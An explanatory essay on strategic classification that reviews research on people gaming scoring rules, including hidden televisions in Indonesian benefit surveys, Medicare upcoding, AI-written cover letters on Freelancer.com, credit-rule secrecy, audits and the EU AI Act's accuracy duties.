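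About six months later, a separate national survey put all four questions to about 300,000 households. In provinces where the benefit interview had included the television question, people were 16% less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. A year later, that difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect.

People could have responded by hiding their televisions or by not buying any. The researchers checked sales data from shops and found that sales hadn't fallen in the provinces with the television question. They estimate that at least 94% of the drop in reported ownership came from underreporting. People can also respond by changing their actual behaviour. For example, when England and Scotland taxed houses by their number of windows, some owners boarded up their windows.

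The survey in which households hid their televisions had no influence on benefits. Many probably didn't know that, or didn't want to take the risk. Hiding televisions can cause errors beyond the original rule, because governments use household surveys to measure poverty and often to work out the scoring formula. If better-off families leave their televisions out of a survey, a formula based on it will understate how strongly televisions indicate wealth.

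The experiment can't show whether benefits went to the wrong people, because the government never used the added questions to decide eligibility. If it had, some better-off families who hid a television might have become false positives. But the formula draws on 34 characteristics of a household and its home, so one hidden television would probably have changed few decisions. The response was smaller and briefer than in Colombia. Indonesian households didn't know the formula, and each could falsify only its own answers, whereas a Colombian official could change thousands of records.

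### Why insurers record more diagnoses

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for older people. In one part of it, Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide the cover. It pays more for people it predicts will need expensive care, based on their age, sex and recorded diagnoses. Without this adjustment, insurers would lose money on sick people and have a reason to avoid them.

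The adjustment also gives insurers a reason to record as many diagnoses as they can, because an extra diagnosis raises the payment whether or not the patient needs more treatment. Recording diagnoses that patients don't have is called upcoding and is illegal. The payment formula works as a selection rule for diagnoses. A false positive is an extra payment for a condition the patient doesn't have, and a false negative is a real condition that earns the insurer nothing extra. The insurer does the gaming, and the patient may not know about it.

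Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, ask how the government could tell which insurers game most. Let *d* be the share of an insurer's patients who really have a condition, and *r* the share for whom the insurer records it. The insurer chooses *r* to maximise

*R*(*r*) − λ × *c*(*r* − *d*),

where *R* is the payment, *c* is the cost of exaggerating, and λ measures how reluctant the insurer is to game. In one of their examples, *R*(*r*) = *r* and *c*(*r* − *d*) = (*r* − *d*)². The best choice is then *r* = *d* + 1/(2λ), which gives these results for two insurers:

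| | True rate | Reluctance to game (λ) | Recorded rate | Share of recorded diagnoses that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 5% | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Insurer 2 | 12% | 30 | 13.7% | 12% |

An auditor who relied on recorded rates would investigate Insurer 2, which simply has sicker patients. The auditor can't work out λ from the records either, because the true rate is unknown and a recorded rate of 10% could be entirely accurate or entirely invented.

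Chang and colleagues prove that the auditor can nevertheless rank the insurers by estimating what each would have recorded for the same patients. If both had patients with a true rate of 12%, Insurer 1 would record 17% and Insurer 2 would still record 13.7%. The proof assumes that the data include every relevant difference between the insurers' patients, and that any remaining difference in recording is gaming. An insurer that was better at finding undiagnosed illness would therefore appear to be gaming.

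In a simulation with 20 insurers, the best version of this method found an average of 86% of the five worst offenders within seven audits, compared with 52% for a standard method that looks for unusual records. The simulated insurers that gamed most had very different patients from the rest, and the new method has its greatest advantage in that situation. When all insurers had similar patients, the two methods did about equally well.

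The researchers then applied the method to the Medicare records of 37,893 people. Data from private insurers are hard to obtain, so they ranked American states by how readily doctors and hospitals there recorded diabetes. States with more for-profit health providers tended to rank higher, which fits the suspicion that profit encourages upcoding. But this evidence is weak, because they compared the ranking with 104 features of state health systems, and about five would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Of the five features with the strongest positive links to the ranking, only one passed. The ranking also doesn't measure how many diagnoses are false.

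### Telling false diagnoses from better care

Insurers say they record more diagnoses because they screen patients more thoroughly. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, test this explanation with death records. A real illness raises a patient's risk of dying and a false diagnosis doesn't, so if an insurer invents diagnoses, the patients it records as ill will die less often than patients who really have the illness.

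Suppose that a disease raises the chance of dying within a year by 20 percentage points. Among one insurer's patients, however, those with the diagnosis are only 15 points more likely to die than similar patients without it. If a share *m* of the recorded diagnoses is false, the expected difference is (1 − *m*) × 20 points, so

*m* = (20 − 15)/20 = 25%.

This is the share of the insurer's recorded diagnoses that are false positives, or one minus its precision. (The full formula also allows the effect of the disease to vary with patients' other characteristics.)

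Zapzalka and colleagues used traditional Medicare, in which the government covers patients directly, to estimate the true effect of each disease. They then studied people who had just moved from traditional Medicare to a private insurer. These people had medical histories that predated the insurer's influence, which made it easier to compare similar patients.

The researchers found clear signs of misreporting for two diagnoses that raise payments. One was a form of malnutrition that the government later dropped from the payment formula because of suspected abuse. For the other, they looked at five insurers separately, and the estimate of misreporting was clearly above zero for two of them. As a check, they also tested two diagnoses that don't affect payments, and found no clear sign that insurers invented them.

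This is much closer to a count of errors than a ranking is, but it covers only false positives. The method assumes that insurers record every real case of a condition that raises payments, which rules out false negatives. Dropping malnutrition from the formula must have created some false negatives, since insurers no longer receive anything extra for patients who really are malnourished.

Other assumptions could make the estimates too high or too low. An insurer that screens thoroughly, as insurers say they do, may find real cases early, when they are less dangerous, and the method would count some of these as false. The method also assumes that nobody has a reason to exaggerate in traditional Medicare. Chang and colleagues, a team that overlaps with this one, point out that doctors and hospitals in traditional Medicare may gain from recording extra diagnoses too. If its records also contain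 false diagnoses, diseases will look less deadly in them than they are, and the method will underestimate how much private insurers invent.

The method also works only for diseases that greatly increase the risk of death, because estimates for other diseases are too uncertain to be useful. It therefore provides little evidence about milder conditions, which may be easier to exaggerate.

Estimates of the total cost of upcoding vary widely. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of over $12 billion a year from a 2022 report to Congress on Medicare payment policy. Zapzalka and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 billion in overpayments from a 2025 article in the journal *Health Affairs Forefront*. The second figure is unofficial, and the two estimates may cover different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that upcoding quadrupled in three years. Both estimates count only overpayments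 and leave out real illnesses that went unrecorded.

### When cover letters stop predicting interviews

Freelancer.com connects employers with people who do short jobs online, such as building a website. Applicants name a price and write a short letter. In April 2023, the platform gave its higher-paying members a tool that writes a letter for a particular job. Employers can't see who has used it.

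*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million applications from the three months before the launch and the five months after. It measured how closely each letter matched the job advertisement by comparing the important words in the two texts. Before the launch, applicants with better-matched letters were more likely to get a callback, which on this platform means a private message from the employer.

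Applicants used the tool for about 17% of all letters after its launch, and in more than three quarters of these cases they sent the letter within a minute. The tool made letters match the advertisements much more closely, and those who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most. This is the blurring case in Cowgill's theory, where help with writing makes strong and weak candidates harder to tell apart. Employers then changed what they relied on:

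| | Change after the tool's launch |
|---|---|
| Link between matching and callbacks, all letters | −52% |
| Letters written with the tool | −70% |
| Letters written without the tool | −36% |
| Letters to employers who had hired before | −51% |
| Letters to employers who hadn't | −28% |
| Link between reputation and callbacks | +22% |

Employers gave less credit even to well-matched letters from people who hadn't used the tool. Some of those people may have used ChatGPT instead, but those who had written their own letters benefited less from their effort because others could now produce similar letters in seconds.

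The greater weight on reputation, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews, follows Frankel and Kartik's advice to rely less on whatever is easiest to manipulate. This weight should favour established workers over newcomers, even those who would do the job well. Where there are no public reviews, as with a first job or a university application, employers and admissions staff may have nothing similar to use instead.

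None of these figures is an error rate. The weaker link between letters and callbacks shows that employers changed how they choose, which was sensible if letters had become less informative. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to a hire or that the worker completed, but these measures would also be unchanged if employers had chosen worse workers who still finished the job.

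### What happens to strong workers when letters mean nothing

Galdin and Silbert come closer to measuring who gets the job. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs on the same platform between January 2021 and July 2024, and had a language model score how well each letter addressed the job. They also knew how long most applicants spent reading the advertisement and writing the letter, usually under two minutes.

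Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants who spent longer on their letters got higher scores and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star review. Employers seem to have understood this. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher raised an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. In applications from late March 2024 onwards, a similar improvement was worth only about $15. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer had lower scores, and letters no longer predicted a five-star review.

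If letters had stopped predicting good work altogether, the $15 would itself be a source of error, because employers would still be favouring people for their letters. The records aren't enough to tell whether this happened, since they include reviews only for workers whom employers chose, and the later period has only about 1,700 usable cases.

The study's best-known result is that without letters, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before November 2022, then compared it with a simulation of the same market without letters. The percentages therefore do not measure what happened after ChatGPT arrived.

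The records contain no direct measure of ability, so the model infers it, along with the lowest payment each applicant would accept, from the price they asked and the time they spent on their letter. It assumes that writing a good letter takes less effort for able workers, and that all applicants weigh this effort against their chance of getting the job. If some people spent longer on their letters for other reasons, such as having fewer jobs to apply for, the model would wrongly attribute the extra time to ability.

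The changes in the simulation depend on both ability and that lowest payment:

| | Fifth of workers who need the least pay | Fifth of workers who need the most pay |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | hired 14.9% less often | hired 24.1% less often |
| Least able fifth | hired 13.8% more often | hired 38.6% more often |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 24.1% would lower a worker's chance of getting a job from 5% to about 3.8%.

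Without letters, employers can't tell which workers are worth paying more, so they rely more on price. Abler workers on this platform tend to need slightly higher pay, so they get fewer of the jobs. Each job goes to at most one person, so hiring a weaker worker displaces someone else, as in the earlier example of university places. If the employer would have preferred an abler worker at the price that worker asked, hiring the weaker one produces both a false positive and a false negative.

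The simulation probably overstates how much changed in the first years after ChatGPT, because it removes letters completely. Employers still gave letters some weight, and about half of the link that Cui and colleagues measured remained. The simulation also leaves out everything else that AI may have changed, such as how well people code.

The shift towards reputation that Cui and colleagues found may not prevent many of these errors. In the simulation based on Galdin and Silbert's model, employers can still see each worker's reputation and country, but these and other visible facts explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. An employer who turns from letters to reputation may therefore be replacing a signal that has become unreliable with one that was never very informative about ability.

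Employers would have little reason to notice the change. In the simulation, they hire weaker workers but pay 5% less, and end up slightly better off. Workers as a group lose about 4% of what they gain from the market, even though they no longer spend time on letters. In the platform's actual records, the share of jobs that workers completed was only about 1% lower after ChatGPT's release than before.

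## Secrecy, checks and whether reported error rates can be trusted

An institution usually tests a classifier on past cases before using it, and reports the error rates from that test. The people in those cases weren't responding to the classifier. Once people start responding to it, the error rates can change, even if the test was done carefully.

### Why a tested error rate may not last

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2026), in *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, model lenders that are either moderate or strict. Qualified applicants leave their scores alone or pay to raise them. Unqualified applicants either fake a higher score or really improve. The errors depend on both sides:

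| | Qualified, does nothing | Qualified, raises score | Unqualified, fakes | Unqualified, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lender | true positive | true positive | false positive | true positive |
| Strict lender | false negative | true positive | true negative | false negative |

The moderate lender makes no errors if every unqualified applicant improves, but wrongly accepts all of them if they all fake. An error rate therefore depends on both the rule and how people respond to it, and a test on old records measures the error rate only for the response in those records.

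Error rates can also drift without gaming. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine that changes the appearance of the images a medical model receives. It distinguishes such outside changes from feedback loops, in which a model's outputs alter the data it later receives. Gaming is a feedback loop. Retraining on fresh data doesn't end the drift it causes, because people then respond to the retrained rule.

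Overall accuracy may give no warning of any of this. Suppose that 70 unqualified and 70 qualified applicants game their way past the first lender's cut-off, and that the lender later tightens its rule:

| | At launch | After gaming | After tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 60 | 130 | 40 |
| False negatives | 140 | 70 | 160 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 43% | 13% |
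| False negative rate | 20% | 10% | 23% |

Both error rates can also stay the same while the people who are misclassified change. Earlier examples gave the same rates whether a random half of people gamed or the same half always did, and only separate error rates for each group would show the difference.

### Secrecy and bad guesses

If error rates change because people respond to the rule, an obvious remedy is to hide the rule. Fair Isaac, the American credit-scoring company, keeps its exact formula secret for this reason. Evidence from real people gives secrecy some support. Manipulation became visible in Colombia's poverty scores only after officials learned the formula, and in the Kenyan phone experiment, disclosure raised the error of even the rule built to withstand gaming.

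But secrets leak, and people can work out a good deal from the decisions they see. In Germany, volunteers collected people's credit records to reverse-engineer the formula of SCHUFA, the main credit-scoring company. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* studies what happens when applicants learn a hidden rule in this way. Each applicant sees a sample of other people's features and decisions, guesses the rule from them, and responds to the guess. The institution uses a rule designed for people who know it exactly. The paper defines the price of opacity as

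(error rate when people respond to their guess) − (error rate when people respond to the real rule).

A small mistake in the guess can have a large effect. In the example with evenly spread scores and a reach of 10, an open cut-off of 70 makes no errors. If the institution hides the cut-off and everyone guesses 68, people from 58 to 68 raise their scores to 68, and people from 68 to 70 think they are safe and do nothing. The rule rejects them all, including every qualified person from 60 to 70, who make up 10% of applicants. If everyone had guessed 72 instead, the rule would have rejected only the qualified people from 60 to 62, who would have thought the cut-off was beyond their reach.

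Anyone who could get in by guessing could also get in by knowing the rule, so secrecy can only turn acceptances into rejections. Compared with the same rule in the open, it adds false negatives and removes false positives. Let *s* be the share of people whose decision secrecy changes, and *e* the open rule's error rate. At most *e* of the changes can correct a mistake, and the rest create one, so the price of opacity is at least

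(*s* − *e*) − *e* = *s* − 2*e*.

Secrecy therefore makes the rule less accurate whenever it changes the decision for more than twice as many people as the open rule gets wrong. Below that level, it may help or harm. In the example, *s* is 10% and *e* is zero, so secrecy raises the error rate by 10 percentage points.

The paper also tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American site where people lend to each other. Simulated applicants could change six features, such as how much of their card limit they used. When applicants had few examples from which to learn the hidden rule, its error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the open rule's. With 4,096 examples each, it was still about 4 points higher. By then, most applicants moved in the right direction, but many stopped just short of approval.

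Prosper's records include a social network, so the researchers could also examine what individual users would learn from their friends. One user would have got a loan without changing anything, but nearly all of her contacts had been turned down. This misled her about the rule, so she changed her features and lost the loan. Another user could have qualified by making changes that were worth the effort, but he or she knew too few people to realise this and didn't try. Secrecy thus creates a new kind of inequality, in which access to loans depends on whom a person knows.

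These results probably overstate the harm, because the simulated applicants aim exactly at their guess, while someone who knows they are guessing would leave a margin. If everyone who guessed 68 aimed for 71, only people from 60 to 61 would lose out, though the others would spend more. The Prosper test also treats the site's risk score as the truth about who is qualified, so it doesn't show how many people who would have repaid lost a loan.

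The Kenyan result suggests the opposite, but it came from a short experiment with graded payments, in which people had little chance to learn the hidden rule from others. Secrecy may work well when a rule is new but become less effective as people work out the rule.

### When publishing the rule helps the institution

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that an institution can gain when people learn which features it uses, if some of those features reward real improvement. The argument for secrecy assumes that the institution loses. In the paper's model, a firm offers a fixed wage and wants to hire strong candidates. It uses one feature that makes people more productive and another that strong candidates merely tend to have. Anyone who knows about the second feature can fake it with almost no effort.

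Suppose a candidate values a job at 10, and the firm secretly favours members of a programming club, which strong candidates are more likely to join. If the firm publishes this preference, everyone joins and membership becomes useless as a signal. Strong candidates then need another way to stand out, such as a demanding course that improves their work. If the effort of taking the course is equivalent to losing 4 for a strong candidate and 12 for a weak one, only strong candidates take it, and the firm can hire without errors. If the figure for a weak candidate is 8, both groups take it. The firm can't tell them apart, but it may still be better off if the course makes everyone productive enough. The weaker recruits are false positives only if the course hasn't made them worth their wage.

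Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers to publish, candidates would prefer secrecy, although under some conditions both sides prefer publication. Once the firm publishes, strong candidates who used to get the job through the club have to pay for the course as well. Wang and colleagues also find that the firm can gain most from publishing when the secret feature predicts well, because strong candidates then have the least reason to improve while it stays secret.

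If candidates could fake the course too, or if nothing they did made them more productive, publication would only remove a useful signal. The result therefore applies better to hiring for skills that people can learn than to fraud detection.

### Secrecy when decisions repeat

An institution that judges people one after another can learn from its mistakes, but secrecy can slow that learning. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study an institution that may change its rule after each applicant. Applicants don't see the current rule but know the earlier ones, as when universities publish last year's cut-offs. They respond to a weighted average of the earlier rules, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the next one.

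When the rule is open, applicants who can't get in have no reason to change anything, so the institution sees their true features. When it is hidden, they may change their features in the mistaken belief that this will help. The institution then sees a profile that several different kinds of applicant could have produced, and learns less from each mistake. Let *k* be the largest number of starting profiles that people could make look the same. Apart from constants and minor terms, the paper's method for a hidden rule makes at most

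*k* × 1/(1 − γ)

times as many mistakes as the best guarantee for an open one. The second factor reflects how long old rules linger in people's minds. It is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9. Shao and colleagues also prove that each factor is unavoidable in some settings, at least for methods that don't use randomness.

These are worst-case limits for a sequence of applicants chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible, so an ordinary lender shouldn't expect ten times as many. They count all mistakes together, so they don't show whether the extra ones affect qualified or unqualified people. The model also assumes that the institution learns after every decision whether it was right, but real lenders rarely find this out about people they reject.

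### Publishing several possible rules

An institution could take a middle course between secrecy and full disclosure by publishing a list of rules and saying that it will use one of them. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a firm that announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who want to be sure of passing must prepare for both. In the model, people are this cautious and change their features only if the change would satisfy every rule on the list.

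The simplest version publishes a range for the cut-off. If the real cut-off is *t* and the top of the range is *T*, everyone who responds aims for *T*, so

effective reach = ordinary reach − (*T* − *t*),

or zero if that is negative. In the example with a reach of 10, the institution could use a cut-off of 60 and announce that it lies somewhere from 60 to 70. Unqualified people can't reach 70, so they don't try. Qualified people from 60 to 70 may raise their scores to be safe, but those who don't bother get in anyway. This is a real advantage over an open cut-off of 70, which rejects qualified people who don't game. But it lasts only as long as people remain cautious. If half of the unqualified people from 50 to 60 gambled on a cut-off of 60, they would win, and 5% of all applicants would be false positives.

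A range can restore the accuracy the rule would have if nobody gamed, but can't improve on it. A list of different rules can. Hikri and Rosenfeld built a data set with two features in which no straight line separates the qualified people from the unqualified, and limited the institution to straight-line rules:

| Rule | Accuracy after people respond |
|---|---|
| Open, ignores gaming | 62.9% |
| Open, allows for gaming | 88.4% |
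| One of two published rules | 94.5% |
| One of three published rules | 99.2% |

According to the paper's main text, the rule that ignores gaming errs only by accepting unqualified people, and the open rule that allows for gaming errs only by rejecting qualified ones. An appendix attributes "many false positives" to the open rule. This looks like a mistake, because the same sentence links the errors to a very high social burden, which arises when qualified people are far from being accepted. The 11.6% of errors that remain are therefore false negatives, as one would expect from a stricter rule.

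With three published rules, the one that makes the decisions is the same rule that was 62.9% accurate on its own. The other two only discourage unqualified people from trying, and this alone raises accuracy by 36 points. An error rate for the deciding rule would therefore mean little without a statement of what applicants knew.

The data suit the method unusually well. The extra rules work by bending the boundary between those who get in and those who don't. An open rule with a bent boundary might also have done well, but the test didn't include one. On American employment records with simulated responses, accuracy rose as the institution was allowed to be vaguer about its weights, then levelled off. When the researchers trained an open rule and added vagueness afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than a coin toss, so an institution can't simply describe an existing rule less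 clearly.

Longer lists have mixed effects on qualified people. For a given rule, adding possibilities to the list can never make it easier to guarantee acceptance. But an institution that may use a list can choose a more lenient rule, and in another simulation the social burden fell at first as the list grew, then rose moderately. On the employment records, models with similar accuracy often imposed very different burdens. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest that regulators should limit how vague an institution may be and let it choose within that limit.

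### Audits and demands for proof

An institution can also leave its rule open and check what people tell it. Suppose it audits a share *q* of the applications it would accept. Anyone caught gaming loses the place and pays a penalty *F*, measured like the cost of gaming in units of what acceptance is worth. Gaming is then worthwhile only if it costs no more than

1 − *q*(1 + *F*).

If the institution audits one application in five and the penalty equals the value of acceptance, this comes to 0.6. A reach of 10 points shrinks to 6. In the example with evenly spread scores, if audits always uncover gaming, the results are:

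| | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 60, no audits | 10% | 0% |
| Cut-off 60, audits | 4.8% | 0% |
| Cut-off 66, audits | 0% | 1.2% |
| Cut-off 70, audits | 0% | 5.2% |

With a cut-off of 70, audits hurt qualified people. Those from 60 to 64 no longer dare to game, and auditors catch a fifth of those from 64 to 70 who do. An institution that raised its cut-off to allow for gaming must therefore lower it again when it introduces audits. Otherwise it will punish qualified people for gaming that they had to do to pass.

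Audits are most useful when reach is unequal, because an accurate audit affects only people who game, while raising the cut-off hurts people who can't. If half of applicants have a reach of 10 and the rest have none, no cut-off alone can bring total errors below 5%. With the same audits and a cut-off of 60, errors fall to 2.4%, and the rule rejects no qualified people.

But audits deter only gaming that involves a false claim an auditor could detect. If an applicant opens another credit card before applying for a mortgage, her application is still true, and an auditor will confirm it. Penalties also deter people less if they have little to lose or expect to hide the evidence. If auditors sometimes mistake honest people for cheats, audits will also discourage cautious, honest applicants.

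Even perfect detection of fakes may not spare qualified people from paying to raise their scores. Couto and colleagues changed their model so that moderate lenders caught every fake. This generally reduced the burden on applicants and encouraged honest improvement, but some of the harm persisted. Judging by the model's payoffs, this is probably because a strict lender has no reason to relax its standard once every qualified applicant pays to raise their score and every unqualified one fakes. It then earns exactly as much as a moderate lender that catches fakes, so qualified people go on paying. Outcomes that were bad for applicants also became more common when there were fewer lenders, although the effect wasn't steady.

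Institutions can instead demand proof from everyone, such as payslips. This works best if proof is easy for qualified people to supply and hard for others to forge. It fails qualified people who lack proof, perhaps because their employer pays them in cash or they have moved between countries.

Suppose people game the first lender's rule as first described, and the lender then stops all the gaming by asking for payslips. Its errors return to 60 false positives and 140 false negatives. But a tenth of the 560 qualified people it would now accept have no payslips and abandon their applications. That adds 56 false negatives, and the false negative rate rises from 20% to 28%. These people don't appear in the lender's figures, because it never rejected them. Even if the lender learned which of the people who completed the form were qualified, it would calculate a false negative rate of 22%.

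### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, regulates AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must maintain appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state their accuracy and the measures used. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, also requires them to "perform consistently" in these respects. A classifier that was accurate at launch but became less accurate as people learned to game it could therefore fail to meet these requirements.

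These parts of the article don't specify which measures of accuracy a provider must use. An overall accuracy figure could hide all the changes in the lender's table at the start of this section. But the Act requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could fill this gap.

The duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender's older model could therefore remain exempt even if gaming changed its errors completely, because a change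 in applicants' behavior isn't a change in the model's design.

Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after launch. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the 2026 changes dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must instead issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027.

European data protection law already limits how far institutions can keep their rules secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The assessment company gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, then refused to explain further, citing trade secrets.

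The court ruled that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision used their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula isn't enough. The company doesn't necessarily have to disclose the whole algorithm. For a credit profile, the court suggested it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to information that involves trade secrets.

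The right covers decisions that significantly affect people and are made solely by automated means. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that, under a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a credit score itself counts as such a decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it.

An explanation of what would have changed the result helps people who want to game the rule as much as people who want to improve. It also reaches people with few contacts, who fare worst when applicants have to guess the rule. European lenders therefore can't assume that applicants will stay ignorant of the rule, and an error rate that depends on their ignorance may not last. The ruling gives people a way to contest individual mistakes, but those who complain are unlikely to be typical, so their cases can't show how common mistakes are.

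### What a reliable report of errors would include

A lender can estimate how many qualified people it turns away by accepting a random sample of those it would normally reject. Suppose the first lender accepts a random 38 of the 380 applicants it would have rejected, and 14 of them repay. It can infer that about 140 of the 380 were qualified, which gives a false negative rate of 20%. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 26%. The lender also loses money on the test, since the other 24 borrowers default.

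The sample must be random. If loan officers choose the most promising rejected applicants, the estimate of how many rejected applicants would repay will be too high. The lender must also draw the sample after people have applied and offer the usual terms, since a different loan could change who applies or who repays. For a detection rule, the office can investigate a random sample of people whom the rule didn't flag. Most of them will be innocent, so the office has to weigh the intrusion against what it learns. Audits that target suspicious cases can't replace this random sample, because they miss guilty people who look ordinary.

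A report should give both error rates for each group, which requires larger samples. A group that supplies a quarter of the sample has a margin of error about twice as wide as the whole sample's. The institution must also know who belongs to which group. The 2026 European Union regulation makes this easier by letting more companies and public bodies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary, and under strict safeguards. Few institutions record how easily people can raise their scores, which is the difference that matters most for gaming. They could use rough substitutes, such as whether an applicant paid for advice.

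Loans take months or years to go bad, so even a careful report describes people who applied some time ago. It should give the dates of the applications, the rule in force at the time and what applicants were told about it. Whoever compiles it should also count the people who began an application and gave up, and check how many in a random sample of them were qualified.
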